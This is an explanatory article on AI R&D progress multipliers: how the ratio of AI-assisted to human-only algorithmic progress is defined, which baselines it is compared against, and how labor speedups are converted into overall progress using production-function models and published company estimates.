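# Progress multipliers: measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

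## What is a progress multiplier for AI research, and who uses it?

A progress multiplier, in full an "AI R&D progress multiplier", is the rate at which AI algorithms improve when researchers use AI, divided by the rate at which they would improve without it, given the same computing power. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI makes as much progress as five weeks without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) named and defined the measure in order to estimate how soon AI that can do AI research might lead to far stronger AI. Similar figures have since appeared in AI companies' safety policies and in the news.

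Progress multipliers became a practical concern once AI took over a large part of AI research work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AI's share of the approved code there rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI carried out 1% of the company's R&D work by itself, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August it carried out 26%. These figures show AI's share of the work rather than how much it speeds up research, which is what a progress multiplier is meant to measure. A company could hand nearly all its coding to AI and still find new methods barely faster than before, if coding was never what held it up.

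### What AI researchers do

Most AI research is a cycle of experiments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland split into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means having ideas, such as a better training method, deciding which to test first, and working out what the results imply for the next test. Implementation means writing the code, running the experiment, and watching for crashes and odd results. They think implementation is easier to automate, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Skill at selection is called "research taste".

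In their sketch of a typical month at a leading AI company, most of the computing power goes into one big training run, the long computation that produces the next model. Several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, and between those runs its members do even smaller ones to test and debug their code. Ideas that work at the smallest scale move up to the next, and the most promising eventually become part of the big run. The chips stay busy throughout because one team's experiments run while another team writes code.

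The computing power that the teams share is called experiment compute, to distinguish it from the training compute used for the final run. Experiment compute limits how much AI help can achieve. Even if AI could write the code for an experiment in seconds, the team would still have to wait for its turn on the chips and then for the experiment to finish. Full-scale training runs are slower still and, according to Chan and colleagues, can take three months or more.

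### Better algorithms and more compute

An AI developer can get a more capable model by training it with more compute, or by finding a way to get more capability from the same compute. The second is called algorithmic progress (or sometimes "software progress"), and it is the only kind the multiplier covers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, also counts whole changes of approach as algorithmic progress, such as the field's move from game-playing systems to large language models. It attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to increased compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so a given result needs about a third of the compute it needed a year earlier.

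Forecasters combine the two sources of progress into one quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in which a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance. Effective compute has then grown fourfold, meaning that a developer using the old algorithms would have needed four times the old model's compute to match the new one.

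The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide when two models have "the same performance." Earlier studies often used a model's accuracy at predicting text. METR points out that this measure misses the gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or carry out tasks. No single benchmark works for both a very weak and a very strong model. METR relied instead on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. The difficulty of comparing performance affects any claim about the pace of algorithmic progress, and therefore any multiplier, which is a ratio of two such paces.

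Forecasters leave compute out of the multiplier mainly because better algorithms feed back into research faster than better hardware. A company can use a better algorithm in its next model almost at once, and that model can then help with the research. A better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction before it helps. People who study whether AI research could enter runaway acceleration expect it to happen through algorithms first.

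### The simplest case

Kokotajlo and Lifland frame the multiplier as a question to a company: how many weeks of research without AI would equal one week with it? If the answer is five, the multiplier is 5. An answer of one means AI makes no difference, and an answer below one means AI slows the researchers down.

The time a project needs for an advance is the time the human-only baseline would need, divided by the multiplier. The baseline is an imagined project in which people do the research without AI assistance. If the baseline would need one year for an advance, the real project needs about ten weeks at a multiplier of 5. An advance worth four human-only years takes a little under ten months. The first multiplier in *AI 2027* is 1.5, for early 2026, at which a year's worth of research takes eight months. These calculations assume that the multiplier stays constant, but in the forecasts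 it changes.

A multiplier of 5 makes algorithmic progress five times faster, but AI as a whole improves by less than that because its progress also depends on growth in compute. Suppose algorithms account for half of all progress and growing compute for the other half, as in the scenario's estimate. If AI help doesn't change the growth of compute, overall progress runs at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1, or three times its old rate. The same company can therefore be moving "five times faster" in algorithms and "three times faster" overall, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

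### Where the measure came from

The idea grew out of attempts to forecast when AI would match people at all mental work. A short history of the field by AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind the scenario, goes back to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, and converted expected gains in algorithms into an equivalent amount of compute. In that model, progress was steady, and the possibility that AI might help with the research was left out.

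Davidson (2023) included that possibility in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and broke the problem into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the stronger AI would need. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows.

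Davidson then estimated how long the transition would take with and without AI's help. A toy model that counted only human investment, as though nobody used the AIs for real work, gave about eight years. A more careful model of human investment, with more of the bottlenecks, gave about twelve. When AI could take over research and other economic tasks as it became able to do them, the estimate fell to about five. Davidson was thus already comparing progress with and without AI, as a progress multiplier does. Twelve divided by five is 2.4, which resembles a progress multiplier averaged over the whole period. It isn't quite one, because automation in Davidson's model also speeds up chip design and raises spending on training.

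Kokotajlo and Lifland narrowed the comparison to algorithms, held compute nearly fixed, and estimated the ratio directly. Their forecast was a supplement to *AI 2027*, whose fictional leading company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to build the next. For each stage in the story, they guessed how long people alone would need to reach the next stage, then how much the AI available at the time would speed them up. Their multipliers rise from 5, for AI that has taken over the coding, into the thousands for superintelligence. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

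### Why people want one number

Forecasters use progress multipliers because predicting when AI will reach a milestone requires estimating how fast research will go, as well as how much progress remains. Their forecasts are very sensitive to the speed they assume. When AI Futures replaced the model behind the scenario in December 2025, it forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. The change came more from better modeling than from new evidence about AI, and much of it came from assuming that AI would speed up research less in the years before coding is fully automated.

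A single number also lets researchers ask many people the same question. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups gave closer medians of 20.5% and 18%. With so few participants, these percentages are only suggestive. Some written answers also suggested that participants had understood "threefold" differently from the organizers, who had carefully defined it in terms of the growth of effective compute since 2018.

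According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's current safety policy includes a threshold for faster AI progress. The threshold is met when the overall capabilities of the company's AI improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in the autumn of 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an earlier threshold, meant as an early warning, by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

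Governments have less evidence to work with because companies hold most of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030. One reason they give for possible acceleration is that AI might speed up AI research. Such a wide range of outcomes is hard to plan for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies and outside organizations, with government support, to start tracking how much AI R&D has been automated and how this affects the pace of progress. Their proposed measures include how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labor.

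The multiplier also helps people outside the field understand AI progress. Few of them have a feel for a growth rate in effective compute, but it is easy to picture five weeks of work done in one. Lifland, interviewed in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), called concrete scenarios a good medium for reaching a wide audience, and the multiplier serves a similar purpose within the scenario. News outlets also favor a single figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

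### Three questions about any multiplier

The progress multiplier compares the pace of a real project with that of an imaginary one in which people work without AI. Anthropic's threshold compares the company's current pace with its past pace, when it also had less compute and a smaller staff. Chan, Winter and colleagues start from today's pace, which already includes a good deal of help from AI, and calculate that at ten times that pace a year's progress would take about five weeks. All three comparisons are expressed as "so many times faster", but they could give quite different answers for the same company in the same month.

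How much a speedup in one part of AI research speeds up the whole depends on what else the research needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI could speed up coding about a hundredfold and still speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to choose them. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cautions that this does not amount to eight times as much research.

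A progress multiplier is hard to measure because it compares how fast algorithms improve with AI's help to how fast they would improve without it. People inside and outside AI companies can observe the first rate, with some difficulty, but not the second, because no AI company runs a second copy of itself without AI.

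## What exactly is compared with what?

No leading AI company works without AI, so Kokotajlo and Lifland had to describe an imaginary one as the human-only baseline. An appendix to their forecast lists the conditions that define this company. They admit the conditions are inelegant and invite others to improve them. The conditions matter because changing them would change the multiplier for the same AI.

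### The two imagined projects

Both projects start with the same technology. In one, the leading AI developer carries on as normal and uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress, while in the other it isn't allowed to use AI for that purpose.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest letting each project increase its total compute and the size of its largest training run by only about 1%, and only to try out improved algorithms. Without a limit, some of the apparent improvement in research would come from having more chips. They concede that the limit may be too strict and that it is hard to draw a clean line. AI companies' compute grows much faster, threefold a year by Kwa's estimate, and some of that growth goes to experiments. A company's algorithms may therefore improve faster partly because its researchers can run more experiments, so we can't calculate a multiplier from its pace of progress alone.

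The project "without AI" still uses some AI. Existing models can play what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role". Researchers can experiment on them, use them to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by a model instead of a person), and train other models on their output, which is called distillation. But AI is not allowed to choose the experiments, write the code for them or improve the training process. Kokotajlo and Lifland want the multiplier to cover only the kind of work that human researchers do now.

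It can be hard to tell which side of this line a use of AI falls on. Suppose a model writes a million practice problems using a method that people designed. Both projects can do that, so it doesn't raise the multiplier. A stronger model that wrote better problems with the same method would speed up both projects, and the multiplier wouldn't include its contribution. If AI devises a better method, only the project with AI benefits. Kokotajlo and Lifland do count building better training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, as one way a superhuman coder would help. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder does a top engineer's coding far faster and in many copies, but doesn't choose the research.

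The workforce is also imaginary. Both projects employ as many researchers as OpenBrain, the leading company in the scenario, would have if its past growth had continued and nobody had automated any research. Their starting compute comes from a similar projection. To find another company's multiplier, one keeps OpenBrain's projected staff and compute but gives the staff that company's AI.

The reason for this comparison is that a multiplier based on a company's actual staff and compute could rise even if the AI had not improved. Suppose AI does nearly all the research at a company, and its 1,000 human researchers could manage only a twenty-fifth of the present pace by themselves, so the multiplier is 25. The company then dismisses half of them, which hardly affects the AI's work. If the remaining 500 could manage only a thirty-fifth of the present pace, a multiplier based on the actual staff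 would jump to 35, although the AI is no better. More compute could also raise the multiplier, because AI can make better use of a very large supply than people can.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fixed workforce only the "least bad solution" they have found, because it makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular company. It also differs from what people usually measure, since employees who estimate how they would manage without AI are thinking of their own colleagues and chips. The difference shouldn't matter much while AI has had little effect on hiring, but it could become large if companies stop replacing researchers who leave.

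Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a faster project uses them up sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave this effect out of the multiplier and include it in their estimates of how long the human-only baseline would need. The multiplier therefore compares the two projects on the same problems, even though the project with AI reaches the hard ones sooner. AI might also lead researchers to pursue a different agenda than they would without it. The two projects would then have no matching experiments to time, so an estimator would have to compare what the two agendas achieve overall.

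### How much AI the baseline keeps

When Kokotajlo and Lifland ask a company their question, the weeks "without AI" are weeks with "no post-2024 AIs", so the researchers would still have the chatbots and coding tools of 2024. Other parts of the *AI 2027* project used different cutoffs. A survey of researchers used a world without post-2022 AI as its baseline, and the multipliers displayed beside the scenario appear to assume a 2023 cutoff.

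Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a claim Anthropic made for its model Claude Mythos Preview, uses a still earlier date for its baseline. The essay is mainly about how much faster employees work, which is different from the progress multiplier. It compares them with employees who have no AI assistance "or only 2020 AIs", treating the two as equivalent. That is reasonable because the AI of 2020 could do very little research work.

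The multiplier for a given cutoff is the full multiplier, measured against no AI, divided by the speedup that the permitted AI would give. Suppose the AI of 2024 made research 1.2 times as fast as it would be with no AI, and today's AI makes it three times as fast. The multiplier is then 3 against a baseline with no AI and 2.5 against one with 2024 tools, because 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5. If early tools helped only a little, the choice between a 2020 and a 2022 cutoff barely matters.

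A cutoff that moves forward over time distorts the multiplier more. If each generation of AI makes research twice as fast as the one before, the multiplier is always 2 when measured against the previous generation, but rises from 2 to 4 to 8 when measured against no AI. Forethought, a research organization, starts its model of runaway software progress from a figure of this sort. Its "initial speed-up" is how much faster software improves once AI has automated AI research, compared with the recent pace. That recent pace already includes any help researchers were getting from AI, so the figure would be lower than a multiplier measured against researchers working without AI.

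A recent cutoff is still more practical, because researchers can remember how they worked a year or two ago, while many would struggle to imagine their present job with no AI at all. But readers who see "five times faster with AI" will naturally assume the comparison is with no AI. Anyone who publishes a multiplier can avoid this misunderstanding by stating the cutoff alongside it.

### Faster than without AI, or faster than before

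Historical acceleration is today's rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period, whatever caused the change. It compares the company with itself a few years ago instead of with the imaginary company. The earlier pace is on record, unlike the imaginary company's, but historical acceleration can be higher or lower than the multiplier.

Suppose algorithmic progress is as fast today as it was earlier, but would have slowed to 0.6 times that pace without AI. Historical acceleration is then 1, and someone who only watched the new models come out would conclude that AI had made no difference. But the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

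The pace could fall like this because each improvement tends to take more work to find than the last. According to Cotra, before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by continually adding researchers and compute. If they added less of these, or if the difficulty of finding ideas grew faster, progress would slow unless AI made up the difference.

The same problem affects a company that has already sped up. It uses up the easy ideas faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that AI had to make Anthropic's researchers roughly four to nine times faster to double the company's progress, and perhaps ten times faster to sustain the doubled pace after several months. These are rough figures from a simple model, but the mechanism is plausible. Historical acceleration could stay at 2 for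 a year while the multiplier kept rising.

Growth in compute has the opposite effect. In an example from Kwa, a company's compute grows eightfold over two years, and AI makes its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Under Kwa's assumptions about how labor and compute combine, AI doubles the pace of research and the additional compute multiplies it by about 2.5. Research therefore goes 5.1 times faster, but only the factor of 2 is due to AI. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would bring the observed acceleration below 5.1.

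*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main conclusions of METR's assessment of Anthropic. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.) METR found that the pace had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The doubling is a measure of historical acceleration, and turning it into a comparison with and without AI requires the judgment about what caused the increase.

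The ratio depends considerably on that judgment. If AI accounts for half of the increase, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.5 times its old pace without AI, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. If AI accounts for the whole increase, the ratio is 2. It is higher than 2 if progress would have slowed without AI. A baseline with no AI at all would raise these figures somewhat, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, since Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI, as Cotra notes.

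### Algorithmic and overall progress

METR's doubling differs from a progress multiplier in another way too. It refers to overall progress, not to algorithms alone. The earlier calculation, in which a multiplier of 5 tripled overall progress, is one case of a general formula:

overall speedup = share × multiplier + (1 − share)

The share is the fraction of overall progress that better algorithms would supply without AI's help. The formula works because effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their doublings add up. Suppose that, without AI, algorithmic efficiency and training compute each double twice a year. Effective compute then doubles four times a year, and the share is one half. A multiplier of 5 raises the doublings from algorithms to ten a year, which makes twelve with the two from compute, so overall progress is three times as fast. If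 algorithms supply two thirds of progress instead, the same multiplier makes overall progress about 3.7 times as fast.

| Progress multiplier | Overall speedup if algorithms supply half of progress | Overall speedup if they supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 25 | 13 | 17 |
| 250 | 126 | 167 |

Both estimates of software's share of AI progress are little more than informed guesses, though they come from people who study the question. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, counting everything except compute as software, including better data and better prompting. Redwood Research puts the share at about two thirds. At that share, AI that made algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

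By the same formula, for AI to double overall progress, the progress multiplier has to be 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. This agrees with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Someone who reads that AI has doubled a company's overall progress and assumes the progress multiplier is 2 is therefore underestimating it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a shortcut for this conversion. They drew on Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing as usual. They estimated an overall speedup of about 1.5 to 20 times, typically around 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for algorithms, because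 they attribute about half of current progress to training compute.

Doubling the overall speedup is close enough when the speedup is large. An overall speedup of 5 corresponds to a multiplier of 9 by the formula and 10 by doubling. Doubling works badly at the bottom of the interviewees' range, where an overall speedup of 1.5 corresponds to a multiplier of 2 by the formula and 3 by doubling. People are now trying to measure multipliers at the low end, so they should use the full formula.

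Another easy mistake is to use today's share, because algorithms account for a larger share of the total once AI has sped up algorithmic progress. In the example with twelve doublings a year, ten come from algorithms, so their share has risen from one half to five sixths. Using five sixths in the formula with a multiplier of 5 gives an overall speedup of 4.3, but the correct answer is 3.

### Discoveries that people would never make

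Each of these comparisons assumes that people working alone would eventually make the same progress. That may be false for very capable AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to at some point make discoveries that human civilization never could, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The multiplier for such a discovery would be infinite, because people working alone would never make it.

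They raise this problem themselves while defending the multipliers late in their scenario, which reach 1,000,000 by 2035, and they say they aren't sure how to handle it. They suggest treating such a number as a sort of average. AI might be 1,000 times faster than people in some fields, more than that in others, and infinitely faster in the rest, which would in effect "average out" to a million.

A literal average of the multipliers across fields would be infinite, because the multiplier is infinite in any field where people can make no progress. A better method is to add up the progress in all fields first, then divide AI's total by people's total. Suppose there were a common scale for the value of discoveries, and AI made 99.9% of its progress in fields where people can make none. In the remaining fields, suppose AI is 1,000 times as fast as people. People alone would then progress at a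 millionth of AI's total pace, so the multiplier would be 1,000,000. It is finite because people would still discover something each year, even though most of what AI discovers would remain out of their reach.

This version also has problems. The multiplier can no longer be used to estimate when a particular advance will arrive, because if humans alone would never make the advance, dividing their infinite number of years by even a million still gives infinity. This version also needs the common scale, for which effective compute is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that effective compute rates new software by how much compute the old software would have needed to match it, but there may be no such amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best chess programs, even after billions of years of study,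 and some old algorithms might likewise never match new ones, however much compute they had. In that case, the scale also gives an infinite value.

None of this matters much for a multiplier of 1.5 or 5, where AI is mostly speeding up work that people know how to do, but it becomes a problem later in the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone would take to get from an AI vastly better than the best human researchers at AI research to one vastly better than people at every cognitive task. Their median was 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years, though they thought the upper end was probably too high. With a range that wide, readers can't learn much from a multiplier about how fast AI is moving compared with people. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't try hard to estimate the highest multipliers precisely, because they thought the story would go much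 the same if the multiplier leveled off at 1,000.

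## How does faster research labor turn into faster progress?

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, technical staff estimated that they were around four times as productive with the model as they would be with no AI. Anthropic also estimated that this made its overall progress less than twice as fast. Both estimates could be right, because AI research needs computing power as well as labor. Converting the productivity gain into a gain in progress requires knowing what "four times" measures and how strongly progress depends on labor.

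### What "four times as productive" can mean

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote the essay on the Mythos claim, lists four things that people might mean by productivity uplift:

- Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The speedup covers everything they do, including meetings.
- Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, to match it. The new people would have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the current staff.
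- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI is a share, such as the share of code that AI wrote.

A worked example from METR (2026) shows how far these measures can diverge. An engineer divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The engineer then does best by spending four hours on each, with or without AI.

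Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day. With AI, the engineer produces four of each. Producing four of each without AI would take 24 hours, so current work acceleration is 3. But the value of the day's work rises only from about 1.8 to 4. An engineer without AI who worked 2.2 times as fast would produce the same value, so serial labor acceleration is 2.2. The two figures differ because the engineer would write fewer pull requests if each took five hours.

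Suppose a whole company works like this, and quadrupling its staff would help as much as doubling everyone's speed. Matching a serial acceleration of 2.2 would then take about five times as many people. If AI also wrote 90% of the code, the company could describe the AI's effect in a single week as a speedup of 2.2, 3 or 5, or as 90% automation.

Adding researchers helps less than making researchers faster, because some work has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Faster engineers would finish each round sooner.

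Greenblatt's conversion to progress starts from serial labor acceleration, but an employee who answers a survey may well be thinking of the speedup on their current work. That figure is usually higher because it includes what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, and counts them at the full time they would have taken by hand. Asking about the old workload gives too low a figure. The engineer's old day of four documents and 0.8 of a pull request now takes 4.8 hours, a speedup of only 1.7, but this ignores the benefit of writing more pull requests now that they take less time. METR shows that the uplift in value lies between these two figures, provided people divide their time sensibly.

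### From labor to progress

To convert labor into progress, Greenblatt uses this rough formula:

algorithmic progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb–Douglas production function. The exponents add up to one, so tripling both the staff's speed and their experiment compute would triple the rate of progress. Each exponent is an elasticity, so with compute unchanged, 1% more labor gives about 0.55% more progress. Doubling labor makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.

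The progress multiplier holds compute fixed, so the compute term drops out. A serial labor acceleration of 4 therefore gives a multiplier of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. If algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, the share Greenblatt uses, overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall rate of progress takes a multiplier of 2.5, which requires a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3. These figures describe rates at a given moment and don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

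Kwa's example, in which researchers 3.5 times as productive doubled the pace of research, uses the same exponents. The 3.5 is lower than 5.3 because it is the productivity multiple needed to double algorithmic progress alone, which would make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, with compute making up the rest. The choice makes a large difference:

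| Labor exponent | Progress multiplier at 4× labor | Overall speedup at 4× labor | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

With an exponent of 0.7, a company whose staff really worked four times as fast would already have doubled its overall progress, but with an exponent of 0.3, its staff would still have to become about five times faster again to reach that point.

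One way to estimate the exponent is to look at what companies spend. A company should shift money between chips and salaries until an extra dollar adds the same amount of progress in either place. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that, at that point, each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the labor exponent at about 0.33.

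But companies buy labor by hiring more people, not by making people faster. If quadrupling the staff again has the same effect as doubling their speed, a one-third share of spending implies an exponent of 0.5 for serial speed, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. This is weak support, because the one-third figure isn't for the whole research budget and companies may not divide their money well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also proposes an easy, direct test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

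### When scarce compute sets a ceiling

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, enough labor can make progress arbitrarily fast without a single additional chip. Many people doubt this, because experiments take compute. The usual alternative is a "constant elasticity of substitution" function, or CES. With labor and compute weighted equally, it is:

progress = [½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Labor and compute both start at 1, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas with both exponents at 0.5. When ρ is negative, adding labor shrinks the labor term toward zero and leaves only the compute term, so progress can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ) however much labor the company adds. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated this ceiling for a range of ρ values. The table adds the function's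 values at 4 and 40 times the labor.

| ρ | Progress at 4× labor | Progress at 40× labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2.0 | 6.3 | none |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 1.95 | 2 |

At four times the labor, the answers are so close that nobody could tell from a company's present pace which row is right. At 40 times, they differ greatly, so a formula that works well for today's AI may be far off for AI that does most of the research.

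Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used a figure for US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that scarce compute would soon stop a runaway acceleration. Davidson expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In the economic data, the ratio of labor to capital changes only about twofold, and the changes reflect more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can also get more out of their chips by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early, options that a washing machine factory doesn't have.

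Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These are informed hunches, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor. Davidson acknowledges that someone who thinks experiments are the real limit could accept a low ceiling.

A commenter on Davidson's essay objects that the function's ceiling is measured from an arbitrary starting point. If the starting point were a single slow researcher with today's chips, the same function with ρ at −0.4 would predict that adding labor could never make progress more than about six times as fast. Yet today's companies are far more than six times as fast as one slow researcher. Compute for AI experiments has grown much faster than the research workforce, so labor may now be the scarcer input, and adding it could help more than the table suggests.

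Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and labor substitute for each other inside AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying disproportionately more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. It equals 1 for Cobb–Douglas, and when it is below 1, scarce compute puts a ceiling on progress.

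The main model gave a σ of 2.58, which means there is no ceiling. A second version assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional labor achieves nothing without more experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large the experiments need to be.

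Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both results. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and the second version depends on that number. Davidson has a separate argument against the second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

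### How much labor would double overall progress?

Anthropic's system card cites the company's "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output" without giving them. From these, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would require an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt puts the required uplift at about 5x and believes that the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) would require about 8x.

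Each answer implies a labor elasticity. If algorithms supply two thirds of overall progress, doubling the whole takes a progress multiplier of 2.5, and the elasticity is the logarithm of 2.5 divided by the logarithm of the labor acceleration required. For Anthropic's 40 that comes to 0.25. If algorithms supplied all progress, a multiplier of 2 would be enough and the elasticity would be 0.19. The more of overall progress one attributes to training compute, the higher the implied elasticity:

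| Source of the estimate | Labor acceleration needed | Elasticity if algorithms supply all progress | If two thirds | If half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| AI Futures model, according to Greenblatt | 8 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

By Greenblatt's formula, a labor acceleration of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast, not twice as fast. However, Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

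Anthropic may have assumed that compute is a severe bottleneck. A CES function with ρ at about −0.67 also requires 40 times the labor for a multiplier of 2.5. That value of ρ is within the range of economists' estimates, but it caps the multiplier at 2.8. Anyone who defends Anthropic's figure this way must accept that even unlimited superhuman researchers, working with today's chips, couldn't triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

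Alternatively, the 40 may not be a serial labor acceleration. If AI made pull requests 79 times faster in METR's example, instead of five times, current work acceleration would be 40 but serial labor acceleration would be only about 9, close to the AI Futures figure. If Anthropic's staff were answering a question about their current tasks, much of the disagreement could come from the two sides measuring different things. Greenblatt allows for something like this, writing that the result of a survey that mostly captures "vibes" might have to reach 40 before overall progress doubles. Without Anthropic's calculation, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

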